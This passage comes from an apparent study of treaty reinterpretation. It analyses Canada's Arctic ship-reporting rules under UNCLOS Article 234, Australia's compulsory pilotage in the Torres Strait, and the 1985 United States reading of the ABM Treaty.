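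In *Northern Canada Vessel Traffic Services Zone Regulations*, a 2010 joint paper for the committee's 88th session, the United States and INTERTANKO supported Canada's aims but argued that Arctic states should propose such measures to the IMO "rather than act unilaterally". They relied on the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, and made two legal objections.

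The first concerned reporting. Canada had skipped the SOLAS procedure for making ship reports compulsory, in which IMO bodies examine the proposal and shipping companies and chartmakers normally have six months to prepare.

The second concerned vessel traffic services, shore stations that track ships and inform or direct them, somewhat like air traffic control. SOLAS lets a coastal state make their use compulsory only in its territorial sea, within 12 miles of shore. Either Canada meant its system to be compulsory out to 200 miles and had exceeded its authority, or it meant the system to be voluntary and the English text of the regulations was wrong.

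In the paper, the United States and Intertanko also doubted that the system would work. A requirement for "traffic clearance" suggested an advanced service with trained controllers and good radar coverage, and they found it hard to see how Canada could provide such coverage over so large an area. They warned that ships might expect help that nobody could give, which would itself be dangerous.

They asked the committee to find that Canada had not followed the IMO's requirements, and to invite Canada to submit a proper proposal if it wanted the system to remain compulsory. In the meantime, they said, governments should encourage their ships to report voluntarily.

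Canada replied on 5 October that Article 234 "provides a complete legal justification" for NORDREG. The two sides were citing different treaties. The joint paper does not mention Article 234, and the United States has never joined UNCLOS. Canada has a fairly strong argument that it did not need IMO approval, because the article does not require it and Canada's delegates had made clear in 1974 that they disliked the IMO's pace. Its argument for requiring clearance is weaker, because Article 234 covers laws against pollution, while directing traffic is also a matter of safety, for which states had agreed a separate procedure. Reporting places little burden on a ship, but a power to refuse entry is much harder to reconcile with due regard for navigation.

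Under the American proposal, captains would have sent much the same reports to the same coast guard, but voluntarily rather than under threat of a fine. A ship's report to NORDREG is therefore poor evidence that its flag state accepts Canada's reading. Reporting looks more like a practical arrangement than an agreement on meaning. The legal dispute did not close the passage to commercial traffic. In 2016 the Crystal Serenity, the first luxury cruise liner to make the voyage, carried about a thousand passengers through.

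Canada did not give way. The Government of Canada left the 2010 regulations unamended for more than 15 years.

### Russia and the Northern Sea Route

Russia has also used Article 234 to control the Northern Sea Route, which runs along its Arctic coast. Under rules that its transport ministry approved in January 2013, a ship needs permission from the Northern Sea Route Administration to sail there. That September, the administration published a notice about the Arctic Sunrise, a ship belonging to the campaign group Greenpeace. The administration had refused the ship a permit, and said it had sailed in the route's waters without one from 24 to 27 August and risked causing pollution. It cited Article 234 in the notice and described the waters as ice-covered for most of the year.

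Arctic sea ice is near its yearly minimum in late August. That does not defeat the Russian claim, because the article's test is how long the ice lasts over the year, and the coastal state's power is not limited to the frozen months. But Greenpeace campaigned against Arctic oil drilling, so an observer could reasonably wonder whether pollution was the administration's only concern. The duty not to discriminate gives little protection when officials can refuse individual ships on grounds that are hard to check.

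The United States sent Russia a diplomatic note about the route in May 2015, five years after sending one to Canada. Moscow had changed its position considerably since 1973, when its draft treaty articles emphasised freedom of the high seas and its delegation helped defeat Canada's clause. Denmark has also prepared draft legislation under Article 234 for Greenland.

Russia's practice supports the view that Arctic coastal states may control shipping without going through the IMO. But the more broadly Canada reads Article 234 of UNCLOS, the harder it is for Canada to object to how Russia uses it. Canada and Russia also cannot settle the article's meaning between themselves, because UNCLOS has many other parties.

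### What the Polar Code settled

The IMO produced its own Arctic and Antarctic rules in the International Code for Ships Operating in Polar Waters, or Polar Code. Chircop's *Canada's Implementation of the Polar Code* lists the resolutions that created the code in November 2014 and May 2015 and made it binding from 1 January 2017 by amending SOLAS and MARPOL. The code sets standards for ships' design, construction and equipment, requires a Polar Ship Certificate for certain waters and bans any discharge of oil or oily mixtures.

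The IMO's code for icy waters gave Canada much of what it had wanted from foreign ships in 1970, with the consent of the states that register them. Oral suggests that the code may have resolved part of the dispute over how to protect the passage. The code also makes it harder for Canada to argue, as its delegates could in 1974, that there are no adequate international rules for these waters.

The Polar Code does not settle whether a coastal state may add its own rules, or whether Canada can require ships to report 200 miles from land. The code's environmental rules bind states through MARPOL, and under Article 9 of MARPOL, nothing in that convention prejudices any state's present or future claims about coastal jurisdiction. Governments could therefore accept the code without giving up their positions on Article 234 of UNCLOS.

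The IMO has since extended some of the code's requirements to vessels outside the ordinary SOLAS rules, such as fishing vessels and yachts. In March, the Canada Gazette (2026), the government's official journal, published a proposal to align Canadian law with the new requirements on navigation and voyage planning. Canada accepts that SOLAS requires this, so it is following the IMO on ship standards while keeping its own view on traffic control.

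### What melting ice does to the wording

Article 234 gives coastal states special powers only where ice covers the water "for most of the year", and the ice season is getting shorter. Suppose ice covers a channel for nine months of the year. If the autumn freeze comes six weeks later and the spring thaw six weeks earlier, the ice lasts only six months. On a literal reading, the coastal state then loses its special powers there, just as more ships begin to arrive.

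The negotiators did not specify how much ice counts as "covering" an area, how many years of records a state should use, or whether one channel can lose its status while its neighbours stay frozen. The article requires both a hazard and ice that lasts for most of the year. Canada could argue from the article's purpose that drifting ice is still dangerous and an oil spill would still be hard to clean up. That argument is reasonable, but it only addresses the hazard. A reading that kept the powers in force after the ice had gone would make the words "most of the year" redundant.

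Melting also affects a second dispute, over whether the Northwest Passage is a strait used for international navigation. The United States holds that it is, which would give foreign ships a right of transit that Canada could not suspend. The passage opened temporarily in 2007 for the first time on record, and as traffic grows, critics of the American view can rely less on the fact that few ships have ever used it. Oral argues that if the American view prevailed, Canada could do little more than designate sea lanes and separate traffic with the IMO's permission, and apply international rules on discharges.

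Canada also claims the passage as internal waters, over which a state has roughly the authority it has on land, and this claim does not depend on ice. Lalonde (2023) sets out two grounds for it. One is historic right, and the other is that the waters lie behind lawfully drawn baselines, the lines from which a state measures its maritime zones. But Bennett (2010) wrote during the NORDREG dispute that few countries supported the claim. Lalonde records some doubt about whether an American letter on the subject was a formal protest, but this probably matters little now because the United States has rejected the claim so often since.

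### The position in 2025 and 2026

On 31 March 2026, Canada replaced the NORDREG regulations with its *Vessel Traffic Services Zones Regulations* (2025), which combine three sets of rules, for the north, the east and the rest of the country, under Canadian shipping law. According to RRI Canada's *Aligning Vessel Traffic Rules with Global Standards* (2026), the old rules had inconsistent terms and reporting formats that did not match international standards. Transport Canada's *Coming into force of the Vessel Traffic Services Zones Regulations* (2026) confirms that the rules still cover ships of 300 gross tonnage or more, among others. Adopting international reporting formats is a modest concession at most, because Canada's authority to require the reports still comes from its own law.

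The United States still rejects the internal-waters claim, but under a 1988 agreement it asks for Canada's consent before sending its icebreakers through the passage. Neither side gives up its legal position. In 2026, *US seeks Arctic dominance, yet Arctic needs no self-appointed dominant power*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited the agreement as evidence that the United States depends on Canada. The newspaper has an interest in drawing attention to disputes between the two allies, and the agreement covers icebreakers, not all ships.

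Canada's general statements on the law of the sea need careful reading for the same reason. Global Affairs Canada's *Pledge on maintaining the integrity of the International Law of the Sea* (October 2026) described international straits as "global lifelines" and opposed fees and tolls. Canada can support open straits elsewhere without weakening its own claim, because it denies that the Northwest Passage is an international strait.

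Canada is also investing in enforcing its rules. Workers in Vancouver laid the keel of a 158-metre polar icebreaker on 14 October 2026. An icebreaker can reach a ship that has ignored the reporting rules, though it cannot settle what Article 234 means. Byers considers the United States a greater threat to Canada's Arctic sovereignty than Russia or China, and argues that Canada should secure the region well enough that American forces have no excuse to deploy there.

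### The five questions

1. What did the text say? In 1970 states accepted freedom of navigation on the high seas but had not agreed where the high seas began. By 2010 Article 234 allowed national pollution laws in ice-covered waters without IMO approval, while SOLAS had its own procedures for compulsory reporting and traffic control.
2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? Canada tightened the requirements on foreign ships both times, and expanded its own authority in doing so. In 2010 it was stretching an article that it had helped to write.
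3. How did the others respond? The United States protested both times. It negotiated a compromise over the first claim, and took the second to the IMO with Intertanko's support. Russia adopted a similar reading of Article 234 for its own coast.
4. What could each side withhold? In 1975 the United States wanted secure passage through the world's straits and Canada wanted recognition for its Arctic law, so they could bargain over both. In 2010 Canada already had its treaty article, and the United States had much less to offer in exchange for a narrower reading.
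5. Where does it stand now? Article 234 remains in force, and Canada still regulates Arctic traffic through national law. The United States has not accepted Canada's reading, and no court has ruled on the reporting system.

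## Compulsory pilots in the Torres Strait since 2006

From October 2006, Australia required large merchant ships and tankers to take a pilot through the Torres Strait, the shallow passage between its northern tip and Papua New Guinea. A pilot is an expert in local waters who boards a ship and guides it. Canada could defend its reporting rules with a treaty article on ice-covered waters, but Australia had no such article for the strait, so it relied on a recommendation from the IMO. Australia maintained that the IMO had endorsed the requirement. Singapore and the United States replied that the IMO had only recommended pilots.

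Few people doubted that pilots were useful in the Torres Strait. The strait is about 90 nautical miles wide, but large ships can use only the Prince of Wales Channel and the Great North East Channel, which are a few hundred metres across in places. The western part averages 10 to 15 metres deep and has strong tidal streams. In 1970 the tanker Oceanic Grandeur ran aground there and spilled oil, and many oysters in the local pearl farms died after the spill and clean-up.

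### What transit passage allows

When states widened their territorial seas to 12 nautical miles, many straits lost the corridor of high seas through the middle. Without a new rule, foreign ships would have had only innocent passage, which a coastal state can suspend in certain circumstances and which does not cover aircraft or submerged submarines. Semaphore's *Compulsory Pilotage in the Torres Strait* (2007), a paper from the Australian navy, explains that the negotiators of UNCLOS therefore created a stronger right, called transit passage. It allows a ship to cross an international strait from one area of high seas or exclusive economic zone to another, provided that it does so without stopping or delay. The states on either side may not stop the ship or suspend the right.

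States bordering a strait may make laws for ships in transit only on the subjects listed in Article 42 of UNCLOS: traffic safety, discharges of oil and other harmful substances, fishing, and loading or unloading that breaks customs, immigration and similar laws. For traffic safety, they can set sea lanes and traffic separation schemes, which the IMO must adopt first. The list does not mention pilots. Much of the later argument was about Article 42's further rule that no such law may, in its application, have the "practical effect of denying, hampering or impairing the right of transit passage".

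Australia agrees that the Torres Strait is an international strait. But most ships that use it are heading for Australian ports and continue down the inner route of the Great Barrier Reef, through Australia's internal waters and territorial sea. According to Semaphore, that voyage does not count as transit passage. The dispute is mainly about the roughly two ships a day that take the Great North East Channel to or from the South Pacific.

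### What the IMO recommended in 2005

Australia first tried a voluntary system. In a 1991 resolution, the IMO recommended that ships of 70 metres or more, and all loaded oil tankers, chemical tankers and gas carriers, use pilots licensed under Australian law. Many owners complied at first and then stopped, presumably to save the fee. Semaphore reports that 70 per cent of eastbound ships took a pilot in 1995 and 32 per cent in 2001. *Protecting the Environment and Promoting Safe Navigation*, which McCarthy wrote while an official in Australia's foreign ministry, gives 55 per cent for 2001 and 35 per cent for 2003. The two accounts disagree about 2001, but in both the share of ships taking a pilot fell to about a third.

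After a container ship grounded on the Great Barrier Reef, Australia reviewed ship safety across the region. Australia and Papua New Guinea then asked the IMO, in *Extension of Existing Great Barrier Reef PSSA to include the Torres Strait* (2003), to include the strait in the reef's Particularly Sensitive Sea Area (PSSA), an area the IMO recognises as needing special protection from shipping. They also asked for an "extension of the present compulsory pilotage area into Torres Strait". Other governments therefore knew what Australia wanted and discussed it at at least six IMO meetings over the next two years.

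On 22 July 2005, the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted *Resolution MEPC.133(53)*, which added the strait to the PSSA. In the third paragraph, the committee recommended that governments tell ships flying their flag that they "should act in accordance with Australia's system of pilotage". The recommendation applies to merchant ships of 70 metres or more and to oil, chemical and gas tankers of any size.

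Each side could find support in this paragraph. Pilots were already compulsory on the reef, and McCarthy argues that "Australia's system of pilotage" meant that compulsory system. But the committee used the verb "recommends" and addressed it to governments. The paragraph also covers the strait, where pilots were not compulsory, so "Australia's system" could mean compulsory pilots in both places or whatever arrangement already existed in each. An annex to the resolution slightly favours the second reading, since it describes pilotage in the strait as "recommended", though that may only describe the position in 2005.

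The drafting history is also awkward for Australia, which had openly asked for a compulsory area and received a recommendation from the committee instead. Semaphore responds that the IMO usually recommends traffic schemes rather than formally approving them. That is only partly true, because the IMO makes some measures binding, including the ship reporting systems that the United States accused Canada of creating without the IMO.

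### Whether Australia's silence counted

Before the committee adopted the resolution, the United States delegation stated for the record that it read the text as only a recommendation. It said that no state could rely on the text in international law to force pilots on ships passing through the Torres Strait or any other international strait, and Australia did not reply.

The shipping industry treated that silence as significant. At the committee's October 2006 session, the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), speaking also for three other owners' associations, BIMCO, Intercargo and Intertanko, argued that the American statement had summed up the consensus of the 2005 meeting. It asked governments to confirm this in the record.

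Australia's delegation answered that it had kept quiet because the United States, as an IMO member, was entitled to state its position, and that this silence did not mean Australia accepted that position. The records of an earlier meeting of the IMO's Legal Committee showed that Australia and several other states held the opposite view.

The International Law Commission's test is whether the circumstances called for a reaction. The commission wrote it for treaties, but the reasoning also applies fairly well to an IMO recommendation, which is not a treaty. A direct denial of the legal basis for Australia's plan, made as the committee was about to adopt it, seems to have called for a reply. But Australia had already answered in another IMO committee, so a court would probably not have decided the case on this point.

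### From one marine notice to the next

Australia's parliament amended the Navigation Act 1912 to make it an offence to sail through a designated area without a licensed pilot. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), which regulates shipping, announced the requirements for the strait in Marine Notice 8/2006. They took effect on 6 October 2006. Warships and government ships not in commercial service were exempt, and masters who used the strait regularly could apply for an exemption.

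The owners' associations urged their members to use pilots, and they agreed that Australia could require them on its own ships and on any ship sailing directly to an Australian port. They wanted to know how the notice applied to a foreign ship that was only passing through.

Australia responded with Marine Notice 16/2006, which left the offence in place but limited how officials would enforce it. Australia promised it would "under no circumstances" deny, hamper or impair transit passage. Officials would not stop or board a ship for lacking a pilot, but would record an offence by the owner and the master and seek a penalty if the ship later called at an Australian port. They would take no action if no pilot had been available, or if bad weather, an effort to save life or some other unavoidable cause had kept one from boarding.

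Suppose a bulk carrier sails from Indonesia to Fiji in March without a pilot and arrives without interference. In September a new charterer sends it to Newcastle in New South Wales to load coal, and its owner and master now face prosecution for the March voyage. An owner who cannot rule out such a charter has good reason to hire the pilot, and few owners of bulk carriers can rule it out because Australia exports so much coal and iron ore.

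Singapore told the committee that the second notice had "the same practical effect of imposing compulsory pilotage" on ships in transit. It argued that making it a crime to use the right of transit passage is "wholly inconsistent with giving effect to that right", even if the state waits before enforcing its law. Singapore said it appreciated the environmental concerns but could not accept either notice.

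According to McCarthy, Australia replies that a ship has not been denied passage if nobody stops it. He adds that pilots help keep the strait open, because a grounded ship could block the narrow channel for other ships. Semaphore points out that the fee goes to a private pilotage company, so it is a commercial cost rather than a toll.

The second notice was a clever answer to Article 42, which prohibits laws that hamper passage "in their application". Australia promised to leave ships alone at sea, so it could say that its law did not hamper passage, however strict it looked on paper. But the article also covers practical effect, and here Singapore has the better argument, because the penalty was meant to make ships take pilots and they did. Australia's strongest point is that taking a pilot on board barely delays a voyage. That gives other states a reason to tolerate the rule, but it does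 not give Australia the authority to make it. Australia still needed the IMO resolution for that, since pilotage is not on Article 42's list of matters a state may regulate.

Australia's plan also differed from the United States' double-hull rule, which set a condition that a tanker had to meet when it arrived in port. Australia proposed to punish a ship in port for having passed through the strait without a pilot months earlier, on a voyage that may have had nothing to do with Australia.

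Semaphore offers another legal basis, arguing that Australia was protecting a PSSA and that Article 211(6) of UNCLOS permits special mandatory measures for such areas. This argument is weak because Article 211(6) concerns exclusive economic zones, while McCarthy says that the pilotage area lies almost entirely in Australia's territorial sea and internal waters. Article 233 also provides that the convention's section on pollution standards, which includes Article 211, does not affect the legal regime of international straits.

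### How the October 2006 meeting ended

According to Singapore, the chairman said the committee's consensus was that the resolution was a recommendation and gave no legal basis for compulsory pilotage in any international strait. Australia told the chairman it could accept his proposal. It then said that "nothing has changed", that its legislation was fully consistent with the resolution, and that the question was a legal one outside the committee's mandate. Singapore said Australia had clearly accepted the chairman's understanding. The two delegations seem to have left with different ideas of what they had agreed.

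Denmark wanted compulsory pilots in the Torres Strait and promised to support future efforts to obtain them, but its statement may have weakened Australia's case. The Danish delegation regretted that IMO committees had debated mandatory pilotage in sensitive areas at length and had so far been unable to adopt it. If a government that supported the measure thought the IMO had yet to approve it, it is hard to maintain that everyone had understood the 2005 text as approval.

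### Why nobody challenged the rule on the reef

Australia's best evidence came from the Great Barrier Reef. In 1990 the IMO had recommended that ships there act in accordance with Australia's system of pilotage, the same words it later used for the strait. Australia made pilots compulsory on the reef, and no government objected for more than 15 years. In 2006 Australia's delegation said that it had followed exactly the same approach in the strait. If states had let Australia base a compulsory rule on that wording once, it could reasonably expect them to do so again.

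The inner route of the Great Barrier Reef differs from the Torres Strait in its legal status, not in the wording of the IMO's recommendation. The route runs through Australia's internal waters and territorial sea, where ships have no right of transit passage. Other governments may have kept silent because they thought Australia already had enough authority there, whatever the IMO recommended. If so, their silence is very weak evidence of what the same recommendation would allow a state to do in an international strait.

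The two places also differ as precedents. Singapore lies on one of the world's busiest straits, and the American navy wants free movement through all of them. A compulsory rule in the Torres Strait might encourage other states to require pilots, or charge for them, in far busier straits. McCarthy replies that negotiators wrote "Australia's system of pilotage" so that no other state could copy it, and that the IMO has since tightened its criteria for PSSAs. These points are somewhat reassuring, but the United States had objected to the legal principle, which would apply to other straits too.

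### The study behind the rule

Australia commissioned a risk assessment in 2004 to show that it needed compulsory pilots. McCarthy quotes its main results:

| Area | Fall in groundings | Fall in collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Torres Strait as a whole | 45% | 57% |
| Prince of Wales Channel | 54% | 67% |

These figures are predictions. Semaphore cites an earlier analysis, by the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas in 2001, which estimated a 35 per cent reduction in the risk of a major incident. If a third of ships already carried a pilot, and piloted and unpiloted ships were otherwise alike, the 2004 figure of a 45 per cent fall in groundings would mean that a pilot more than halves a ship's chance of running aground.

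At least part of the evidence probably came from a two-day meeting in Cairns in March 2004. The *Ports and Waterways Safety Assessment Workshop Report* (2004) is an annex to a larger document, and its vocabulary closely matches the findings that McCarthy quotes. The workshop used an American method for collecting expert judgement:

1. Participants rated their own expertise against that of the others in the room, and the organisers weighted their later answers accordingly.
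2. They scored 24 risk factors from 1 (the best case) to 9 (the worst), ignoring any safety measures already in place.
3. They scored the same factors again with existing measures included.
4. They suggested new measures and judged how much each would help.

Oil spills and environmental damage both scored the maximum of 9.0 at the second step. Existing measures lowered those scores only to 7.3 and 7.9, respectively. Participants suggested compulsory pilotage 12 times as a response to the volume of commercial traffic, more than any other idea. For poorly trained crews on large ships, they suggested it seven times, but they suggested an audit of IMO training programmes nine times.

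This is a sensible way to find out what experienced people worry about, but the scores do not measure accident rates, and they depend on who attends. Participants reported that all the incidents in one set of shallow-water warnings involved ships without pilots, which supports the Australian case. However, their own list of past groundings included one they blamed partly on pilot error and another on a pilot's poor awareness of the situation.

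Later investigations found more accidents on ships with pilots aboard. Maritime Professional's *Investigation Reveals Queensland Pilotage Safety Concerns* (2012) reports that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) began to examine coastal pilotage in December 2010, after investigating the grounding of the piloted tanker Atlantic Blue in the Torres Strait. ATSB's *Safety issue investigation into Queensland Coastal Pilotage* counted five collisions and nine groundings under pilotage in the reef and the strait since July 1993. It attributed all of them mainly to poor management of the pilotage or navigation. None caused serious pollution. In March 2016, the master of the Navios Northern Star questioned the pilot during a course change in the Prince of Wales Channel because a buoy lay directly ahead. The ATSB classed the event as a serious incident.

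The study's predictions are hard to confirm from accident records because groundings are rare. eAtlas' *Shipping in Torres Strait* counts 14 groundings of bulk carriers and cargo ships since 1970. If one ship grounded every three years, a 45 per cent cut would prevent about one grounding every seven years, and it would take decades to distinguish that from chance.

Other safety measures began at around the same time. IALA's *Reef VTS 21 years of safer navigation through interaction with vessel traffic* reports that groundings among participating ships fell from 1.42 to 0.15 per 10,000 transits in the first seven years of the service that tracks and advises ships in the region. Compulsory pilots may have contributed to this drop, but so may the traffic service. According to DCN, an Australian shipping publication, from 2014 deeper ships also had to use a system that calculates the depth of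 water beneath their keels. AMSA credits that system and the pilots together with making the strait safer.

### What has happened since

McCarthy and Semaphore both report 100 per cent compliance with compulsory pilotage after October 2006, compared with about 35 per cent under the voluntary system. One ship went through the Great North East Channel without a pilot in the first few days, but AMSA did not treat the voyage as a breach because the ship had requested a pilot and none was available.

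The United States and Singapore lodged formal protests, but these did not change what ships did. Because every ship complied in that early period, there was nobody to prosecute, so no shipowner could ask an Australian judge at trial whether the rule was lawful.

Singapore or Australia could in principle have sued the other, because both, unlike the United States, are bound by UNCLOS and its dispute procedures. In *Litigation over Marine Resources*, written in about 2009, Klein discussed whether Australia should worry about being sued over the strait. No such case has led to a judgment. Singapore would have risked a ruling that approved compulsory pilotage in an international strait. A win would have spared only a few ships from having to take a pilot, and their own trade associations advised them to take one anyway. Australia had no reason to sue, because it already had the result it wanted.

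Australia has since moved the rule into newer legislation. AMSA's *Marine Order 54 (Coastal pilotage) 2014* (2014) designates compulsory pilotage areas under the Navigation Act 2012. In February 2023, Steamship Mutual's *Coastal Pilotage* (2023) relayed to the insurer's members AMSA's reminder that the requirements still applied in the strait.

Singapore continues to defend the general principle of navigational rights in international straits. According to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *International Maritime Organization Adopts Singapore-led Resolution*, the IMO Council adopted a resolution at its 137th session that reaffirms these rights. Thirty member states co-sponsored it, including Indonesia and Malaysia, which border the same waters as Singapore.

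### The five questions

1. What did the text say? The IMO recommended that governments tell their ships to act in accordance with Australia's system of pilotage. UNCLOS barred laws with the practical effect of hampering transit passage.
2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? Australia tightened a recommendation into a legal duty for foreign ships. It then softened enforcement without repealing the offence.
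3. How did the others respond? Singapore and the United States protested, and the main shipowners' associations sided with them on the law. Shipowners took pilots anyway.
4. What could each side withhold? Australia controlled ports that most owners might need one day. Its opponents could refuse to endorse its reading at the IMO, and Singapore could have threatened litigation, but neither step would have put a ship through the strait free of the risk of a later penalty.
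5. Where does it stand now? The rule was still in force in 2023, and no international court has ruled on it. The IMO has never turned its recommendation into a requirement, so Australia has the conduct it wanted from ships without the other states' agreement that it may demand it.

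## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dispute of 1985 to 1993

In October 1985 the United States reinterpreted a treaty to loosen its own obligations, unlike Canada and Australia, which reinterpreted shared rules to demand more of other countries' ships. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, appeared to ban testing missile defences in space. President Ronald Reagan's administration argued that the ban did not cover defences that used new technology, such as lasers. This became known as the "broad" reading because it left more room for testing, and the older, stricter reading became known as the "narrow" or "restrictive" one.

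### What the treaty limited, and why

Each superpower deterred the other from attacking by being able to retaliate, and a good missile defence could undermine this. If one side could shoot down most of the missiles that survived its first strike, it might be tempted to strike, and the other side would have a strong reason to build more missiles. According to the official summary published with the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, small defences left each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through. The two governments said in the treaty's preamble that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons.

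The treaty originally allowed each side two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A later protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose Grand Forks in North Dakota. Article I prohibited a defence of the whole country, or a base for one. Article VI required new early-warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outwards, so that they could not guide interceptors defending the interior. The article also barred both sides from upgrading other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, to stop strategic ones.

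The two governments had no court to turn to, so they took their complaints to a Standing Consultative Commission, where each had to persuade the other. Either could withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983. He hoped eventually to protect the whole United States from missiles, partly with weapons in orbit. Deploying such a system would plainly conflict with Article I, but a decision to deploy was years away. The immediate question was how much testing the treaty allowed.

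### The words in dispute

Article II defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V(1) bars both sides from developing, testing or deploying "ABM systems or components" that are based at sea, in the air or in space, or that are mobile on land.

The third text is Agreed Statement D, one of several clarifications that the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of signing. It appears in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). The statement covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles" with components that could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. If such systems "are created in the future", the parties will discuss specific limits on them and agree those limits by amending the treaty. The stated purpose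 is to ensure that neither side deploys ABM systems except as Article III allows.

Suppose the United States wants to put a laser on a satellite and fire it at a missile in a test. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty allowed this. His reasoning, which he later published in the Harvard Law Review, went roughly as follows:

1. Article II lists the components of an ABM system as they existed in 1972, so "ABM systems or components" means systems built from those parts.
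2. Article V(1) therefore bans only space-based interceptors, launchers and radars of the 1972 kind.
3. If Article V(1) already covered lasers, there would have been no need for a separate statement about new physical principles.
4. Statement D accepts that the parties may "create" such systems, and requires their agreement only on limits. They may therefore develop and test a laser anywhere, including in space, but may not deploy it without agreement.

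The narrow reading starts from the same article but takes its main words to be "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles":

1. Anything built for that job is an ABM system. The word "currently" introduces a list of the usual parts in 1972, which the negotiators expected to change.
2. Article V(1) therefore bans every space-based system, whatever its technology.
3. Fixed, land-based systems escape Article V(1), and the parties may develop and test them at agreed ranges.
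4. Statement D deals with these systems. It prevents a country from developing a ground-based laser quite lawfully and then deploying it outside the limits in Article III.

| Device | Testing under the narrow reading | Testing under the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser at a fixed site on land | Allowed at an agreed range | Allowed |
| Laser on a satellite | Banned | Allowed |
| Ordinary rocket interceptor on a satellite | Banned | Banned |

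Both readings prohibited the United States from deploying any of these devices in space without Soviet agreement.

### How well each reading fits the evidence

The text supports the narrow reading. Sofaer's best point was that Statement D must have some effect, but it has one under the narrow reading too, because it controls ground-based lasers. His first premise, that "ABM systems" meant only 1972 technology, is harder to defend because Statement D itself uses the term for devices based on new principles. A defender of the broad reading could answer that the statement needed the phrase "capable of substituting" because lasers were not ABM components in the ordinary sense. That is a fair reply about components, but it doesn't explain the use of the word "systems".

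The negotiating record supports Sofaer more strongly. Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the treaty and was now advising Reagan on arms control, summarised the record in a memorandum of 7 October 1985, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. The United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but the Soviet Union had resisted and only reluctantly agreed to a limit on deploying them. Both governments accepted that "create" could include research, development and testing. Nitze thought the legal position was ambiguous.

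Senator Pete Wilson, a Republican, spent six hours reading the secret record. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* quotes his conclusion that the American negotiators had failed to get the Soviets to accept the narrow reading and then told the Senate they had succeeded. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, also read the record and found no basis for the broad reading. A senator writing in The New York Review of Books complained that both sides had appealed to the record and that doing so had "resolved nothing".

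Even on Wilson's account, it is unclear how much the record could prove. Under the usual rules of interpretation, drafting history serves mainly to confirm a text's meaning or to resolve an ambiguity. If the text signed in 1972 contained a ban, the Soviet Union was bound by it even if it had resisted one in 1971.

The 1972 Senate hearings are the strongest evidence against the broad reading. Senator Henry Jackson asked John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, about lasers. Foster replied that the United States could develop and test them for fixed, land-based defences. Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, also described the treaty in narrow terms. The Congressional Record's *Antiballistic Missile Treaty* lists the exchange with Foster and a statement by Laird alongside Nunn's report of 11 March 1987. Senator James Buckley, one of two senators to vote against the treaty, objected that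 it would stop the country from developing lasers in space.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, argued that Laird had been talking about traditional technologies, but Foster had been asked specifically about lasers. The Heritage Foundation's *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* complains instead that the Senate rushed its hearings and paid little or no attention to future defences, which may be true of the Senate as a whole but does not describe Jackson and Buckley well.

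Later American practice was also consistent. Nitze noted that until October 1985 the government had told Congress and its allies that Article V covered substitute components whatever principles they used. Soviet practice is harder to interpret. Supporters of the broad reading often quoted the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, who had said in 1972 that the treaty put no limits on research and experimental work on missile defence. But he did not distinguish between work in a laboratory, at a test range and in space, so his remark fits either view. Thirteen years of American statements could not prove Soviet agreement, but they made it awkward for the United States to claim that it had always held the wider right.

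### A right that the United States would not use yet

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, made the new reading public on 6 October 1985, when he told NBC's Meet the Press that testing and development involving "new physical concepts" were "approved and authorized by the treaty". Frances Harbour writes that it is unclear whether Reagan had approved this beforehand, and that Secretary of State George Shultz was among those surprised. Five days later, in *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group* (1985), McFarlane told Reagan that the interpretation "came to light" while officials were exploring the treaty for the boundaries of the SDI programme. The reading was not wrong just because officials had found it while looking for room to test, but this gave others good reason to check it.

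Nitze advised against insisting on a right that the government would not need for some time, since the existing five-year, $26 billion programme fitted the narrow reading. He also saw a danger in reading Agreed Statement D in isolation, because the Soviet Union could then do the same with Agreed Statement F, which exempted space-tracking radars without qualification. The Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from its borders, and said it was for tracking objects in space. The American complaint about the radar depended on reading Statement F in the light of the whole treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

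Reagan chose a compromise in his directive of 11 October 1985, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985). He called the broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one for as long as the programme received enough support. He accepted that this would make the research slower, more expensive and less certain. He also wrote that earlier US statements about advanced technology had expressed American hopes for the treaty more than what the two sides had agreed.

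The United States risked little by announcing the claim without acting on it. It had not conducted a test that the Soviet Union could call a breach, and it could still conduct one later. But the announcement also gave the Soviet Union time to object before any such test took place.

### The Soviet Union and the allies object

The Soviet Union responded within two weeks. In Pravda on 19 October 1985, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, wrote that Article V banned space-based systems whether they used existing or future technology. Another Soviet commentary, preserved in the CIA's *Osolapov Rejects Reagan Offer to Share SDI*, described Statement D as strengthening the treaty's main provisions. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the superpowers' talks on nuclear and space weapons stalled that October after the United States insisted on its interpretation.

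Because the treaty had only two parties, the Soviet protest ruled out any agreement on the new reading. It also weakened the argument, popular in Washington, that the United States should not observe limits that the Soviet Union did not consider binding on itself. The Soviet government was now publicly committed to the narrow reading, whatever its negotiators had wanted in 1972.

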